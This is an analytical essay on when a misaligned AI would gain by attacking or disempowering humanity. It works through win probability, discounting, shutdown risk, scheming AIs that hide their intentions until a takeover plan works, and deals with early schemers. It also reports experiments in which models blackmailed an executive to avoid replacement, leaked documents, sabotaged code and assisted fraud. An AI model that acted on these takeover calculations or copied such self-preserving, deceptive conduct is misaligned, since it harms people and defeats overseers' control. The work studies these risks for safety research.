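Satiable goals stop protecting people when the AI is certain to win and would lose nothing by fighting, since it would take everything for even a tiny improvement. But a small loss from fighting restores much of the protection. If the conflict took away 0.05 on the satiable AI's scale of value, the AI would accept a 16% share rather than fight, even if it were certain to win.

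### From a weaker AI to a dominant one

These calculations vary only the AI's chance of winning. In practice, as its advantage grew, the AI would also depend less on people and face less of a threat from them.

| | AI weaker than people | Roughly matched | AI dominant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | Low | Uncertain | Close to certain |
| What the AI loses in a conflict | The power, chips and repairs that people provide | A great deal, since both sides can keep fighting | Very little |
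| Usefulness of human labour | The AI can't run without it | Machines can do some of the work | Machines can do nearly all of it |
| Danger from people | They can switch the AI off | They can still win, and have a strong reason to try | Slight, unless they build a rival AI |

A weaker AI behaves well if people can punish it and would do so. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, imagines an AI with no concern for people that needs zinc to make paperclips and can either buy it or steal it. If it steals, people can fine it, limit its electricity and computing power, or cut off its internet access. The AI will buy the zinc as long as it expects to be punished for stealing. But people will punish a theft only if they would lose less by punishing it than by ignoring it. If the AI stole zinc worth $10 million, and limiting its computing power would cost its users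 $15 million, they might let it keep the zinc. So an AI could get away with small thefts long before it could win a war against people.

An attack at this stage would probably fail, so the AI's choice depends heavily on what it would lose by failing. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) finds that if an AI loses nothing by attempting a takeover, stable cooperation is impossible, because people who anticipate the attempt will try to shut the AI down first.

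When an AI and humanity are roughly matched, the AI has the most reason to kill large numbers of people to win. A commenter under *But why would the AI kill us?* suggested that killing most humans might be the easiest way to win a conflict, and thought this motive especially plausible for a weak AI but negligible for a very powerful one. An AI with only a small lead would risk defeat if it left its opponents able to fight back, while one with an enormous lead could disarm them without killing them.

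The period when the AI and humanity are closely matched could be short. Suppose each side's chance of winning is proportional to its strength, so an AI a quarter as strong as humanity has a 20% chance of winning, and one four times as strong has an 80% chance. If the AI's relative strength doubled every year, it would take four years to get from 20% to 80%. If it doubled every month, people would have four months to reach a settlement.

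An AI could also become able to defeat humans while still needing their labour. For example, it might be able to disable every army's computers before it could run a chip factory. Suppose such an AI has a 95% chance of winning. Victory would be worth only 30, because the factories would produce little without willing workers, while cooperation is worth 40. Attacking is worth at most 0.95 × 30 = 28.5, so the AI does better to cooperate. Victory would be worth more if the AI could force people to keep working, so its dependence on human labour is a better reason to keep people alive than to leave them in control.

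### When each route to conflict matters most

Resource rivalry and human interference give an AI reasons to attack at different stages. Comparing two AIs that each have only one of these reasons shows why.

Of two hypothetical AIs, the first has all the resources it can use. Its project is worth 100 if nobody stops it, and a successful attack would ensure that nobody does. People cannot override the second AI, so its project is certain to be worth 100 if it doesn't attack, but taking what people own would raise this to 120. If either AI attacks and loses, it gets nothing. The figures are invented, and are based on the assumption that people are most likely to use the off switch when an AI has become threatening but they can still stop it.

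| | AI weaker than people | Roughly matched | AI dominant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 5% | 60% | 100% |
| What fighting uses up | 10 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Chance of an override, for the AI that fears one | 20% | 60% | 0.01% |
| AI that fears an override: value of cooperating | 80 | 40 | 99.99 |
| AI that fears an override: value of attacking | −5 | 50 | 99.9 |
| AI that wants more resources: value of cooperating | 100 | 100 | 100 |
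| AI that wants more resources: value of attacking | −4 | 62 | 119.9 |

An AI that fears being overridden attacks only when it is roughly matched with people. When it is weaker, people can easily override it, but force would do little to prevent that. When it is dominant, people are so unlikely to override it that even a small fight isn't worthwhile. An AI that wants more resources attacks only once it is dominant. Before then it has too much to lose from a fight, but afterward it gains by taking what people own because they can barely resist.

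A real AI could easily have both reasons to attack, because people might override its project and also hold resources that would raise its value to 120. Attacking would then be the better choice when the two sides are roughly matched (62, against 40 for not attacking) and also when the AI is dominant (119.9 against 99.99). As the AI grew stronger, people would threaten it less, but their property would be easier to take. Reassuring the AI that nobody will switch it off could therefore prevent the earlier attack but would do nothing to prevent the later one.

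### What happens when one side is far stronger

Goldstein's bargaining model of war applies to an AI with roughly human-level power. Such an AI could carry out cyberattacks, chemical and biological terrorism, and drone attacks, but it would still face difficult questions about how to deal with people. He thinks much weaker systems would pose little risk even if their goals conflicted with ours. He also excludes dramatically stronger systems, because strategic models would no more apply to them than to humans stepping on anthills. The stronger side loses less in a conflict as the gap in power grows, so it has less reason to seek an agreement.

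In the model, even a very strong AI and humans can both do better by making a deal than by fighting, but the deal leaves humans with very little. If the AI has a 99.9% chance of winning and war would destroy a thousandth of the resources, both sides prefer any deal that gives humans between about 0.1% and 0.2% of the total. If negotiating such a deal took the AI more effort than winning the war, it wouldn't negotiate.

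Political scientists have generally found that wars are more common between states of roughly equal power than when one is far stronger. The bargaining model suggests this is partly because very unequal opponents have less room to disagree about who would win. The weaker state usually gives way. When Germany invaded Denmark in April 1940, the Danish government surrendered the same morning. It stayed in office for more than three years, but under German occupation. Hardly anyone died in the invasion, but the Danes still lost control of their country. Humanity could likewise lose control to a dominant AI even if the risk of war between them were low.

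Weak opponents sometimes win, as North Vietnam did against the United States. A common explanation is that the war mattered much more to the North Vietnamese, while American voters and soldiers grew tired of it. People fighting an AI that wanted only some extra electricity would also have more at stake than their opponent. But an AI without voters or casualties might not tire of a war, and it would have little reason to stop if the war used almost none of its resources.

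States also tend to have reasons to spare a weak neighbour, and a dominant AI could lack those reasons. A conqueror may want the population's taxes and labour, and other powerful states may object to the conquest. History is therefore better evidence that weak parties give in than that strong parties treat them well afterwards.

### What power predicts about an AI with unknown goals

The figures so far assume that an AI's goals are known. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) asks how much anyone can predict about an agent without knowing what it wants. He treats power as the range of results an agent can bring about, including those it can only make more likely. For example, someone with $1,000 can do anything they could do with $100, and more.

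Tarsney assumes that the agent chooses whatever has the best expected result by its own goals, and that we have no reason to think it prefers one outcome to another. If one option lets the agent do everything another allows and more, the agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the option extends what the agent can do in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it and would take at least a small risk to get it. Extra money or computing power might have this effect if it helped with every goal the agent could have.

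However, most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that such choices often can't be ranked by power. Suppose an agent has to choose between two kinds of influence over four possible outcomes. A veto lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. A boost lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to a half, leaving the others at one in six each.

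| What the agent wants | Chance of a good outcome with the veto | Chance of a good outcome with the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Three of the outcomes are good and one is bad | 100% | 83% |
| One of the outcomes is good and three are bad | 33% | 50% |

An agent that is easy to please prefers the veto and one that is hard to please prefers the boost, so we can't say which option gives an agent more useful power without knowing which kind it is. An AI deciding whether to fight humanity when it might lose faces a similar choice. A deal could protect it from deletion, the worst outcome, but only a fight gives it a chance at the best one. The satiable AI in the earlier tables is like the agent that is easy to please, and the open-ended AI is like the one that is hard to please.

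The ambiguity disappears for an agent that could get absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever the agent wants, no other position is better for it. Nobody is likely to have absolute power, but nearly absolute power would be nearly as attractive. Most agents that could get it would be tempted, unless they already expected to do very well without it or would have to give up a lot to get it. In a world like today's, where nobody can control everything and trying to gain power is risky, Tarsney thinks we may be able to predict relatively little about what AIs will do from the usefulness of power.

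Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that, for many open-ended goals, extreme power would bring gains beyond those of moderate power. An agent might still decide that nearly absolute power would add little, though they doubt this would generally be the case.

Tarsney's result supports Shulman's view that the usual argument is weaker for AIs that could lose. But it doesn't establish how large the chance of losing must be to deter an AI. Tarsney thinks the most interesting calculation would be how likely an AI is to seek power when its chance of success is limited and failure would be very bad for it. That calculation would require a well-supported view of which goals AIs are likely to have, and he leaves it to future research.

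Like Bales, Tarsney separates gaining power from taking it away from others. If a group of friends were all willing to defer to each other, any of them could choose the toppings for a shared pizza, so they would all have absolute power over it in Tarsney's sense. But he thinks power must be at least partly rivalrous among agents that want different things and won't defer to each other. If an AI could do whatever it liked with people's homes even if they resisted, they would keep those homes only as long as the AI allowed them to.

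### How many ways to win, and what holds an AI back

In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith (2024) breaks the AI's choice into much the same parts as the inequality for when an AI gains by taking power. He adds the AI's inhibitions, meaning its dislike of some of the things it would have to do to take power.

In a later essay, from 2025, Carlsmith illustrates this with an employee who could steal $10 million by hacking her company's payment system. She thinks she has a 50% chance of getting away with it. Even if she succeeds, she will have to leave home and live abroad under a false name. She might decide against it because she likes her job, thinks stealing is wrong, is afraid of prison, or wouldn't value $10 million much if she had to spend it in hiding.

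Carlsmith thinks the classic argument for an AI takeover avoids these complications by assuming that an AI could take over very easily and in many ways. If success is almost certain, the AI can ignore the consequences of failure. If it has many ways to succeed, it can probably find one that doesn't violate its inhibitions. Even a slight preference for having taken over is then enough. In Bostrom's example, an AI that must make at least one paperclip takes over the world so that it can keep checking that the paperclip exists. Carlsmith thinks the silliness of this example shows how little Bostrom imagines an AI would risk or give up by taking over.

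The result changes if a takeover requires even a modest sacrifice. Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to make one paperclip and spend the next week with their family. Taking over the world would let them check the paperclip endlessly, but they would have to spend a month away from home hacking computers and building infrastructure. They would probably stay with their family and accept being slightly less sure about the paperclip. The available takeover might also be much less attractive than a takeover in the abstract. Someone who would gladly accept a peaceful, prosperous kingdom may not want one they would first have to destroy with nuclear weapons.

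The number of ways to succeed matters because an AI's inhibitions may block some and not others. For example, an aversion to lying, killing and breaking into computers might have a 90% chance of ruling out each plan, independently of the rest.

| Number of plans that would work | Chance that at least one is acceptable to the AI |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 50 | 99.5% |

A more capable AI would find more plans, so inhibitions of this kind would restrain it less. But the plans aren't really independent. An AI that objected to disempowering people, by whatever means, would reject all 50. It might still understand "disempowering" differently from its developers and find a plan that only they would count as disempowerment. Developers also can't make an AI averse to every kind of power, because an AI that runs a company has to be willing to hire people, raise money and compete for customers.

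In a comment on Carlsmith's framework, Barnett objected that it seemed to miss his main reason for worrying less about a takeover, which is that taking over the world violently has drawbacks for the AI. The framework can account for these drawbacks, since the AI may dislike what it has to do or end up with a damaged world. Barnett's objection is strongest for an AI about as powerful as people. A very strong AI might avoid most of the damage, and the disagreement would then be about whether any AI is likely to become that strong.

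Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligent AI could take over alone if AI capabilities rise very quickly, but doesn't think this is obvious. Slightly weaker AIs would exist by then, and people could have used them to strengthen computer security and monitor the new system. Other companies' AIs would be improving too.

If several AIs would have to share the winnings of a takeover, each needs a higher chance of success to gain by attempting it. Suppose five AIs with open-ended goals each get 5% of the world's resources peacefully, and each would use up another 5% by fighting. An AI that could take everything alone would gain by attacking if its chance of success were above 10%. If all five were needed and would split the world equally, victory would give each only 20%, so they would need a chance above 50%. They would also have to trust each other to share.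 Copies of one model that all wanted the same outcome might not care about the split, so their threshold would depend on what they could achieve together.

Many AIs can usefully check one another if their goals differ and they find it hard to cooperate. But Carlsmith expects that, by default, people will come to rely on some combination of AIs not choosing to seek power and active efforts to restrict them. He compares this to how societies prevent crime, by making it difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong. As an AI grows stronger, a takeover becomes harder to prevent by restricting the AI, and more depends on its goals.

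### Whether a dominant AI would leave people alone

Some people think an AI with enough of an advantage to take over easily would have no need to. The commenter who thought a weak AI might kill people to win argued that even a moderately advanced civilization could protect itself from humanity with much less than a trillionth of its resources. That would leave people with much less than one chance in a billion of seriously inconveniencing it.

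This is a strong argument against attacking people out of fear, but if an AI keeps people from interfering, they may already be disempowered, even if they are safe. The argument also doesn't cover resources. If an AI needs almost nothing to defend itself from people, it probably also needs very little to take their land.

Thompson thinks a dominant AI would have a selfish reason not to take everything. He draws on the economist Mancur Olson's work on rulers who live by taking from their subjects. A ruler who expects to stay in power gains by leaving people enough to keep them working, because there will then be more to take later. Suppose people produce 100 tonnes of zinc a year as long as they can keep 60, but only 10 tonnes a year once the AI has taken everything. An AI that takes 40 tonnes every year has 120 after three years. An AI that takes all 100 in the first year and all 10 in each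 later year also has 120 by then. From the fourth year on, the AI that takes 40 tonnes a year has more in total, though how much this matters depends on how it values later years.

Thompson also considers several equally strong AIs that each control a different area. If one took too much, people could move some of their zinc production to another AI's territory, so each AI would have a reason to take less. Even an AI with only one opportunity to rob people might pay them in advance, because they could otherwise produce only what they needed themselves, leaving no surplus to steal.

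People would be better off in all of these cases than if an AI took everything, but unless the AI paid them, they would still lose control of much of what they produced. The cases also depend on the AI wanting something that people produce. Thompson relies on comparative advantage to keep people useful, but the AI could build simple machines to mine the zinc. If the machines could produce 500 tonnes a year from the same deposits, the AI would get less by leaving the deposits to people and taking 40 tonnes in tax. People could still refuse to work, but the AI would no longer need their labour.

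An AI has less reason to take people's resources as it gains more elsewhere. If it controls a tenth of the Earth's usable land and energy, taking the rest would give it ten times as much. If its industry in space is already a thousand times as large as everything on Earth, taking the Earth would add about 0.1%. A slight concern for people, or a slight use for them, might then be enough to protect them. An AI that has just become strong enough to win easily, but still gets nearly all its resources from the Earth, has much more to gain by taking what people have.

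## How the AI's time horizon changes the incentive

An AI that defeated humanity would probably have to wait for the benefits. It would first have to repair power stations and chip factories damaged in the conflict, and build machines to do the work people used to do. For an AI that cared only about the next few months, such a conflict would bring losses and no gains. Even an AI with a good chance of winning may therefore have no reason to fight if it cares little about later years.

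### What "long-term" can mean

An AI can be long-term in its abilities, its goals, or the weight it gives to later results. One AI might spend a month designing a chip, keeping track of thousands of steps, and not care what happens to the chip afterwards. Another might want as many proofs as possible to exist a thousand years from now, but lose track of any task that takes more than an hour. This second AI would have a reason to want power but would lack the ability to get much of it.

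An AI whose goal has no end date can still care less about later years. If its yearly discount factor is 0.9, a proof next year is worth 0.9 of a proof today, one in five years is worth 0.59, and one in fifty years is worth 0.005. By contrast, an AI that wants as many proofs as possible by a December deadline gives full weight to every proof before then and none to later ones.

### When it pays to wait for victory

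Suppose that peace gives an AI a share s of the disputed resources every year. Conflict gives it nothing for T years, and after that it has everything with probability p and nothing otherwise. If δ is its discount factor, peace is worth s + sδ + sδ² and so on, which adds up to s ÷ (1 − δ). Conflict is worth p × δᵀ ÷ (1 − δ). The AI therefore gains by fighting only if

p × δᵀ > s.

With a 60% chance of winning and a five-year wait, an AI that gets 10% of the resources peacefully should fight if its discount factor is above about 0.70. If it gets 40% peacefully, its discount factor has to be above about 0.92.

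| Wait before victory yields anything | Discount factor needed if peace yields 10% | Discount factor needed if peace yields 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | practically any | above 0.008 |
| 1 year | above 0.17 | above 0.67 |
| 5 years | above 0.70 | above 0.92 |
| 20 years | above 0.91 | above 0.98 |

The AI's impatience protects people much less if the AI can win and rebuild quickly. A more capable AI would probably do both faster, so a discount factor that kept the AI peaceful at first might not do so as it became more capable.

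The calculation also assumes that the AI gets nothing while it waits. If it could prepare in secret and still collect its share, both plans would bring it the same amount for the first five years. After that, it would be comparing p with s in every year, and discounting would reduce both equally. With a 60% chance of winning and a 10% share, it should attack whether its discount factor is 0.99 or 0.3. If secret preparation used up a tenth of its income, it should attack only if its discount factor is above about 0.46. Impatience therefore protects people better when they watch an AI closely enough that it can't easily earn and prepare at the same time.

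Patience can also delay an attack. Suppose an AI gets 10% of resources each year in peace, and victory would immediately give it everything. It has a 30% chance of winning today and would have a 90% chance in ten years. If its annual discount factor is above 0.87, it gains more by waiting. A less patient AI gains more by attacking now, although it would probably lose. A failed attack might show people that their AI is dangerous, a warning they would not get from an AI that waited.

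*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes an AI with a strong reason to wait. By tampering with the system that rewards it, this AI could get the maximum reward at every moment, forever. People would shut it down if they noticed, so it would have to hide its intentions until it had a workable takeover plan. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) similarly shows that, in its mathematical model, an agent that doesn't discount future rewards loses no power by staying where it is, because it can make any other move later.

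### Impatience and fear of shutdown

The preprint *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* calculates how patient an AI must be to fight over the off switch. The AI earns one unit of reward at each step, and people shut it down with probability v per step. It can give up one step's reward to take over, after which nobody can shut it down. If the takeover uses up nothing else, the AI gains by it when

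δ > 1 ÷ (1 + √v).

The discount factor has to be above 0.91 if the chance of shutdown is 1% per step, and above 0.59 if the chance is 50%. As in Thornley's theorems, a more patient AI would give up more to avoid shutdown. An AI with a discount factor of 0.99 that faces a 1% risk per step would sacrifice up to about 49 steps' worth of reward.

These thresholds are too low for most real situations because the model assumes that a takeover always succeeds. If failure left the AI with nothing, an AI with a discount factor of 0.99 would need a better than 51% chance of success, even if fighting used up no resources. The thresholds are also hard to interpret without knowing how long a step is. An AI with a discount factor of 0.91 per year still gives 39% weight to a reward ten years away, but if the factor is 0.91 per day, it gives only about 6% weight to a reward 30 days away.

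The risk of being shut down can make an AI prefer early rewards, just as impatience can. An AI with a 5% chance of being shut down each year has the same reason to prefer them as one with an annual discount factor of 0.95. But a successful takeover would remove the risk of shutdown, which gives the AI a reason to fight. Impatience would remain after a takeover, and it is a reason not to fight. Someone who knew only that an AI preferred early rewards couldn't tell whether shutdown risk or impatience was the cause.

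Thorstad discusses a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023) that also depends on the AI's patience. They take a set of rewards that makes shutting down the AI's best choice, and swap the reward for being shut down with the reward for some other state that the AI could keep returning to. If the AI discounts future rewards little enough, shutting down is no longer its best choice. Suppose that after the swap, shutdown is worth 1 a year and the other state is worth 10 a year, but the other state takes three years to reach and the AI gets no reward on the way. The AI should keep running if 10 × δ³ is more than 1, so its yearly discount factor δ has to be above about 0.46.

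Krakovna and Kramar assume that the AI is equally likely to have learned either set of rewards if both fit its training. Thorstad finds this implausible. Someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes probably won't steal an unattended albino snake either, even if they have never seen one before. His objection applies to a patient AI as much as to an impatient one, because it concerns what the AI has learned to value.

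### Why impatience can be worse for people

Greenblatt points out in his notes for Redwood Research that most kinds of impatience make a takeover less likely. An impatient AI is more willing to accept a deal and cares less about winning, especially if much of the value will be gone by the time the takeover is complete. But it loses more from delay, so it may be unwilling to wait even a month to keep people alive.

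The next table shows both effects for an AI with a 60% chance of winning and a five-year wait. The middle column gives the smallest yearly share that would keep the AI from attacking. The last column gives the fraction of its total expected gain that it would lose from a month's delay after a takeover.

| Yearly discount factor | Share that keeps the peace | Loss from a month's delay |
|---|---|---|
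| 0.5 | 2% | 5.6% |
| 0.9 | 35% | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 57% | 0.08% |
| 1 (no discounting) | 60% | one part in 66 billion |

People could easily satisfy the AI in the top row, but if it took over, it would spare them only if it cared about them a good deal. An AI with a discount factor of 0.9 is more dangerous. It is patient enough to fight unless people give it more than a third of the resources. It also discounts the future enough that a month's delay would lose it nearly 1% of the value of what it won, so it wouldn't wait a month to spare people if it gave their survival a weight of one billionth.

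Christiano's argument that a tiny amount of concern for people would be enough to save them therefore requires an extremely patient AI. For a weight of one billionth on saving people to justify a month's delay, the AI would have to discount the future by less than about one part in 80 million a year. Greenblatt adds that an AI could act as if it discounted the future steeply for reasons other than impatience.

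A steep discounter also cares more about nearby resources. Suppose an AI could either use the Earth's resources now or spend 20 years building a space industry a thousand times as large. With an annual discount factor of 0.9, it would value the space industry about 120 times as much as the Earth. With a factor of 0.5, it would value the Earth about a thousand times as much as the space industry. Even an AI that discounted by only one part in a million a year would give practically no weight to a galaxy a billion light years away, because getting there would take at least a billion years.

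An impatient AI would want land, power stations and factories that already exist, and people live among them. Having the rest of the universe to use therefore wouldn't lead it to leave the Earth alone. It would still have to get these resources quickly, which favours theft or extortion over a long war.

### Goals that end with the task

Some AIs might not care about what happens after a certain point. Developers often train an AI in episodes, which are separate attempts at a task. An AI that learned to want only a high score in the present episode would have no use for power after the episode ended. If its episodes lasted a month, it would gain nothing from a takeover that needed six months, however likely the takeover was to succeed.

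Carlsmith examines such AIs in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether an AI might behave well in training to gain power later. He calls an AI that does this a schemer. An AI that wants only a high score could also be dangerous, since it might seize control of the scoring if it could do so in time. But he thinks it would be easier to catch than a schemer, because it would have no reason to hold back for a later opportunity. Researchers could put it in an episode where it could alter its own score and see whether it did.

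It is uncertain whether training will produce longer-term goals. During training, developers can adjust the AI only in response to results of its actions that have already occurred. Carlsmith points out that no training process on Earth can directly penalize an AI for neglecting galaxies in the year five trillion. But training will penalize an AI for giving up some of its score this month to improve those galaxies. This is true whether an episode lasts five minutes or a year, so longer episodes don't by themselves pressure an AI to care about the indefinite future.

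Even so, Carlsmith thinks longer episodes make such goals somewhat more likely. An AI trained on them would get used to reasoning about distant consequences and get better at predicting them, so less would have to change for it to start caring about them. He also suspects that an AI trained to care about a whole year is more likely to end up caring about all later years than one trained to care about five minutes, but he calls this intuition very hazy and isn't sure how to justify it.

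He has a more concrete worry about companies that want long-term results. A company that wants an AI to maximize next year's profit can't let it try for a year, score it, and repeat this thousands of times. The company could instead reward the AI when people judge, after a few days, that its decisions are likely to be profitable. The AI might learn merely to impress the judges. If it did learn to care about profit, it would care about results that never occurred during training. The judges might also be unable to tell whether a plan that looked good for the company would do serious harm three years later, so they could reward the wrong long-term goal.

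Once an AI had a long-term goal, training might fail to remove it. Carlsmith argues that a very wide variety of goals could lead an AI to perform well in training, because good performance might help it gain power later. Its score would then be weak evidence of what it wanted. However, the AI would have to expect good performance to bring it power within the time it cared about. An AI whose goal extended only two weeks past the end of training probably wouldn't have this incentive.

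Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, are more worried about systems that plan far ahead. They argue that such agents have an incentive to deceive people and escape their control, and that testing is unlikely to reveal this in sufficiently capable ones. They would ban developers from building them and strictly control the resources needed to do so. *Position* (2025) proposes regulating AI agents based on the sequences of actions they carry out autonomously.

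Regulators could observe how long an AI acts without human direction much more easily than they could find out what it wants. But an AI that works alone for a month may not care about anything after its deadline, and one that answers questions in seconds could have a goal that reaches centuries ahead. A rule based on how long an AI acts alone would limit its opportunities to take power, but regulators still wouldn't know whether it had a reason to.

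### An AI that expects to be replaced

An AI with a long-term goal may have little time to pursue it. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* describes a hypothetical model called CoCo-Q, which works at an AI company in March 2028 and would like to take over the world. CoCo-Q knows it isn't capable enough, so it mostly does its work and occasionally sabotages research that might expose it. By December the company is using a more capable successor, CoCo-R, which eventually takes over the world.

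CoCo-Q can't simply wait until it is stronger, as a patient AI otherwise might. Waiting helps only if a later model takes power and then advances CoCo-Q's goal. The later model might do this because it happens to share the goal, to reward CoCo-Q for having helped it, or because CoCo-Q secretly influenced its training. Redwood Research considers all three doubtful. An AI that cares about its own future gains nothing if its successor cares about the successor's future instead. If developers failed to align an AI, that AI may be no better at aligning its successor, particularly in secret. Developers could also change the training data between models to make shared goals less likely.

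If CoCo-Q thought its successor had a 20% chance of taking over and a 10% chance of sharing its goal, waiting would be worth 2% of what CoCo-Q could get by ruling the world itself. Accepting 5% from people would be better, even if CoCo-Q gave them only a 60% chance of keeping their promise, because the offer would still be worth 3%.

An AI in this position might also attack despite a low chance of winning. Suppose it gets 10% of the resources while it is running, has an annual discount factor of 0.9, and cares about nothing that happens under its successor. If people kept it running indefinitely, it would need at least a 10% chance of winning to justify an attack. If it expects them to replace it in nine months, cooperation is worth 7.5% of one year's resources, while victory is worth ten years' resources, so it should attack if its chance of winning is above 0.75%. If people credibly promised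 to devote 1% of the resources to its goal after replacing it, the chance needed would more than double, to about 1.7%.

The timing of a payment also matters. Redwood Research expects developers to put most of an AI's payment in trust, perhaps until much later, when better tools can show whether the AI kept its side of the deal. An AI with an annual discount factor of 0.99 would value a payment in ten years at 90% of its full amount, while one with a factor of 0.8 would value it at 11%. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* predicts that short-sighted AIs will prefer something they can enjoy soon, and that ambitious, far-sighted ones will prefer lasting influence. It suggests concentrating on deals that both sides can complete and check in the near term. Such deals would suit a short-sighted AI, but a far-sighted one has more reason to take over and would want payment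 that makes it more powerful.

### Whether designers could choose the discount rate

If impatience makes an AI less likely to attack, designers might try to build it in. Researchers who train an AI with rewards often choose a discount factor, which determines how much later rewards count during training. But the discount factor is part of the training method, and the trained AI might still learn to care about a longer period, for the reasons Carlsmith gives.

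An AI that cared only about the near future would also be less useful. Nobody would want to leave it in charge of a twenty-year search for proofs. Its owners could divide the search into monthly pieces and reward the AI for each one, but then people would have to judge whether each month's work was likely to help find a proof. A company that found this difficult would have a commercial reason to build a more patient AI.

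Even if designers succeeded, the discount rate might not last. Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, point out that economists usually assume a constant discount factor, as the calculations above do. An agent with a constant factor never disagrees with its future self about when to act. But rationality doesn't require a constant factor, and Miller and Yampolskiy think a rational AI probably won't have one.

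Suppose an AI weights a result t years away by 1 ÷ (1 + t). Starting a conflict would lose it 10 units of value immediately and gain it 15 a year later. When the conflict is still ten years away, the loss counts as 10 ÷ 11, or 0.91, and the gain as 15 ÷ 12, or 1.25, so the AI plans to attack. When the time comes, the loss counts as 10 and the gain as only 7.5, so it puts the attack off. The AI could keep planning an attack forever without carrying it out. But if it foresaw the delay, it might rewrite its code, or set up a system it couldn't later stop, so that the attack would happen anyway.

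An AI might also measure time differently from its designers. If it discounted future gains by how long it had been running, it could switch itself off for five years while simpler machines prepared the takeover, and the delay would not reduce the value it placed on the result. Miller and Yampolskiy raise a related complication from relativity, which is that clocks moving at different speeds record different amounts of time.

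An AI with a constant, steep discount rate would have no such conflict with its future self and little reason to make itself more patient. It would also care little about what happened more than a few years ahead. An AI that cared only about this quarter's profits would build a more patient AI if doing so raised those profits, even if the new AI was likely to disempower everyone ten years later.

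## What the behaviour of present AI systems shows

The calculations so far assume that an AI chooses the option that best serves its goal. Experiments on present systems can test part of that assumption. If an AI harms people because it is useful, it should harm them more often when they obstruct its goal, and stop when they don't. If it behaved equally badly in both situations, usefulness wouldn't explain its behaviour, though malice, carelessness or confusion might.

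A single alarming transcript therefore proves little. Researchers need at least two versions of the same situation, one with the obstacle and one without, and they need to run each version many times because a model can respond differently each time.

### Threatening a model with replacement

The best-known experiment of this kind is *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, published by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The researchers gave each model control of email at a fictional company. From the messages, the model could learn that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. The researchers tested whether it would threaten to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

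Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed an executive in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The study covered 16 models, and several of the others did so much less often. In another scenario, the model could leak confidential documents to a competitor. In a third, which Anthropic called "extremely contrived", it could let the executive die by cancelling an emergency alert.

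In the main blackmail test, the model had two possible reasons to act. The company was about to replace it and no longer pursued the goal it had given the model. Lynch and colleagues then tested each reason separately.

| | The company won't replace the model | The company will replace the model |
|---|---|---|
| Company and model have the same goal | No model misbehaved | Models still often chose blackmail |
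| Company has turned against the model's goal | Many models leaked documents | Up to 96% blackmail |

The models behaved well when they had neither reason to misbehave, so the misbehaviour wasn't random. Self-preservation can't explain all of it, because many models leaked documents when nobody was threatening to replace them.

The case where a model faced replacement by another with the same goal is harder to explain. An AI that cares only about its goal should lose little if a successor will pursue that goal just as well. The models may have placed some value on staying in operation, or doubted that the successor would share the goal. They may also have imitated the many stories in their training data in which a threatened machine fights back. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

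The setup also made blackmail unusually attractive. According to Anthropic's summary, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, models misbehaved when this "was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals". A model that did nothing would be replaced by evening, so the value of cooperation in the inequality for when an AI gains by taking power was close to zero, and almost any chance of success was enough to favour blackmail. The blackmail rates therefore don't indicate what the same models would do if they had something to lose, or an honest way to object.

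Models may also behave differently if they suspect a test. When Claude Opus 4 wrote in its reasoning that the situation was real, it chose blackmail about 55% of the time, compared with 6.5% when it wrote that it was probably in a test. This suggests that tests understate how often models would misbehave outside them. But the researchers didn't assign these beliefs at random, so the runs in which the model treated the situation as real may have differed in other ways too.

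The result also depends on what counts as blackmail. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a study of what happens when training rewards misbehaviour, counts a response as blackmail only if the model contacts the person and implies that it will expose them unless they comply. A veiled threat is enough. Considering blackmail and deciding against it doesn't count. Neither does simply telling other people about the affair, even though that could ruin the executive's marriage.

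### Newer models on the same test

The Jerusalem Post reports that every Claude model from Haiku 4.5 onwards has scored perfectly on this test, never blackmailing anyone, though Anthropic still treats the problem as unsolved.

The meaning of such a score depends on how the model was trained to get it. *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on invented situations resembling the test. In situations unlike that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models did. Anthropic got the same improvement on the test with a twenty-eighth of the data by training on "difficult advice", in which the AI gives advice about an ethical dilemma instead of facing one itself. Because this material is less like the test, Anthropic thinks its lessons are more likely to carry over to other situations.

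Models from several companies also passed when *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeated the blackmail and document-leak scenarios. Every model clearly refused to leak documents. Some answers in the blackmail scenario hit the length limit before the model had finished, but the reasoning up to that point was always against blackmail. The paper concludes that a real test would need harder, less widely known scenarios. A company that has read about a test can train its models to pass it.

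These results are good evidence that usefulness alone doesn't determine what a model does. Blackmail would have been as useful to the later models as to the earlier ones, but the later models refused. This supports Thorstad's point about scruples, at least for small stakes and familiar temptations.

These results don't show that newer models behave well in general. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four other failures in leading models working as autonomous agents: sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling, and coaching whistleblowers. An AI that helps someone commit fraud, or coaches an employee to report it, can do serious harm without protecting itself. A company that tested only for blackmail would miss these failures.

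### Whether models resist being shut down

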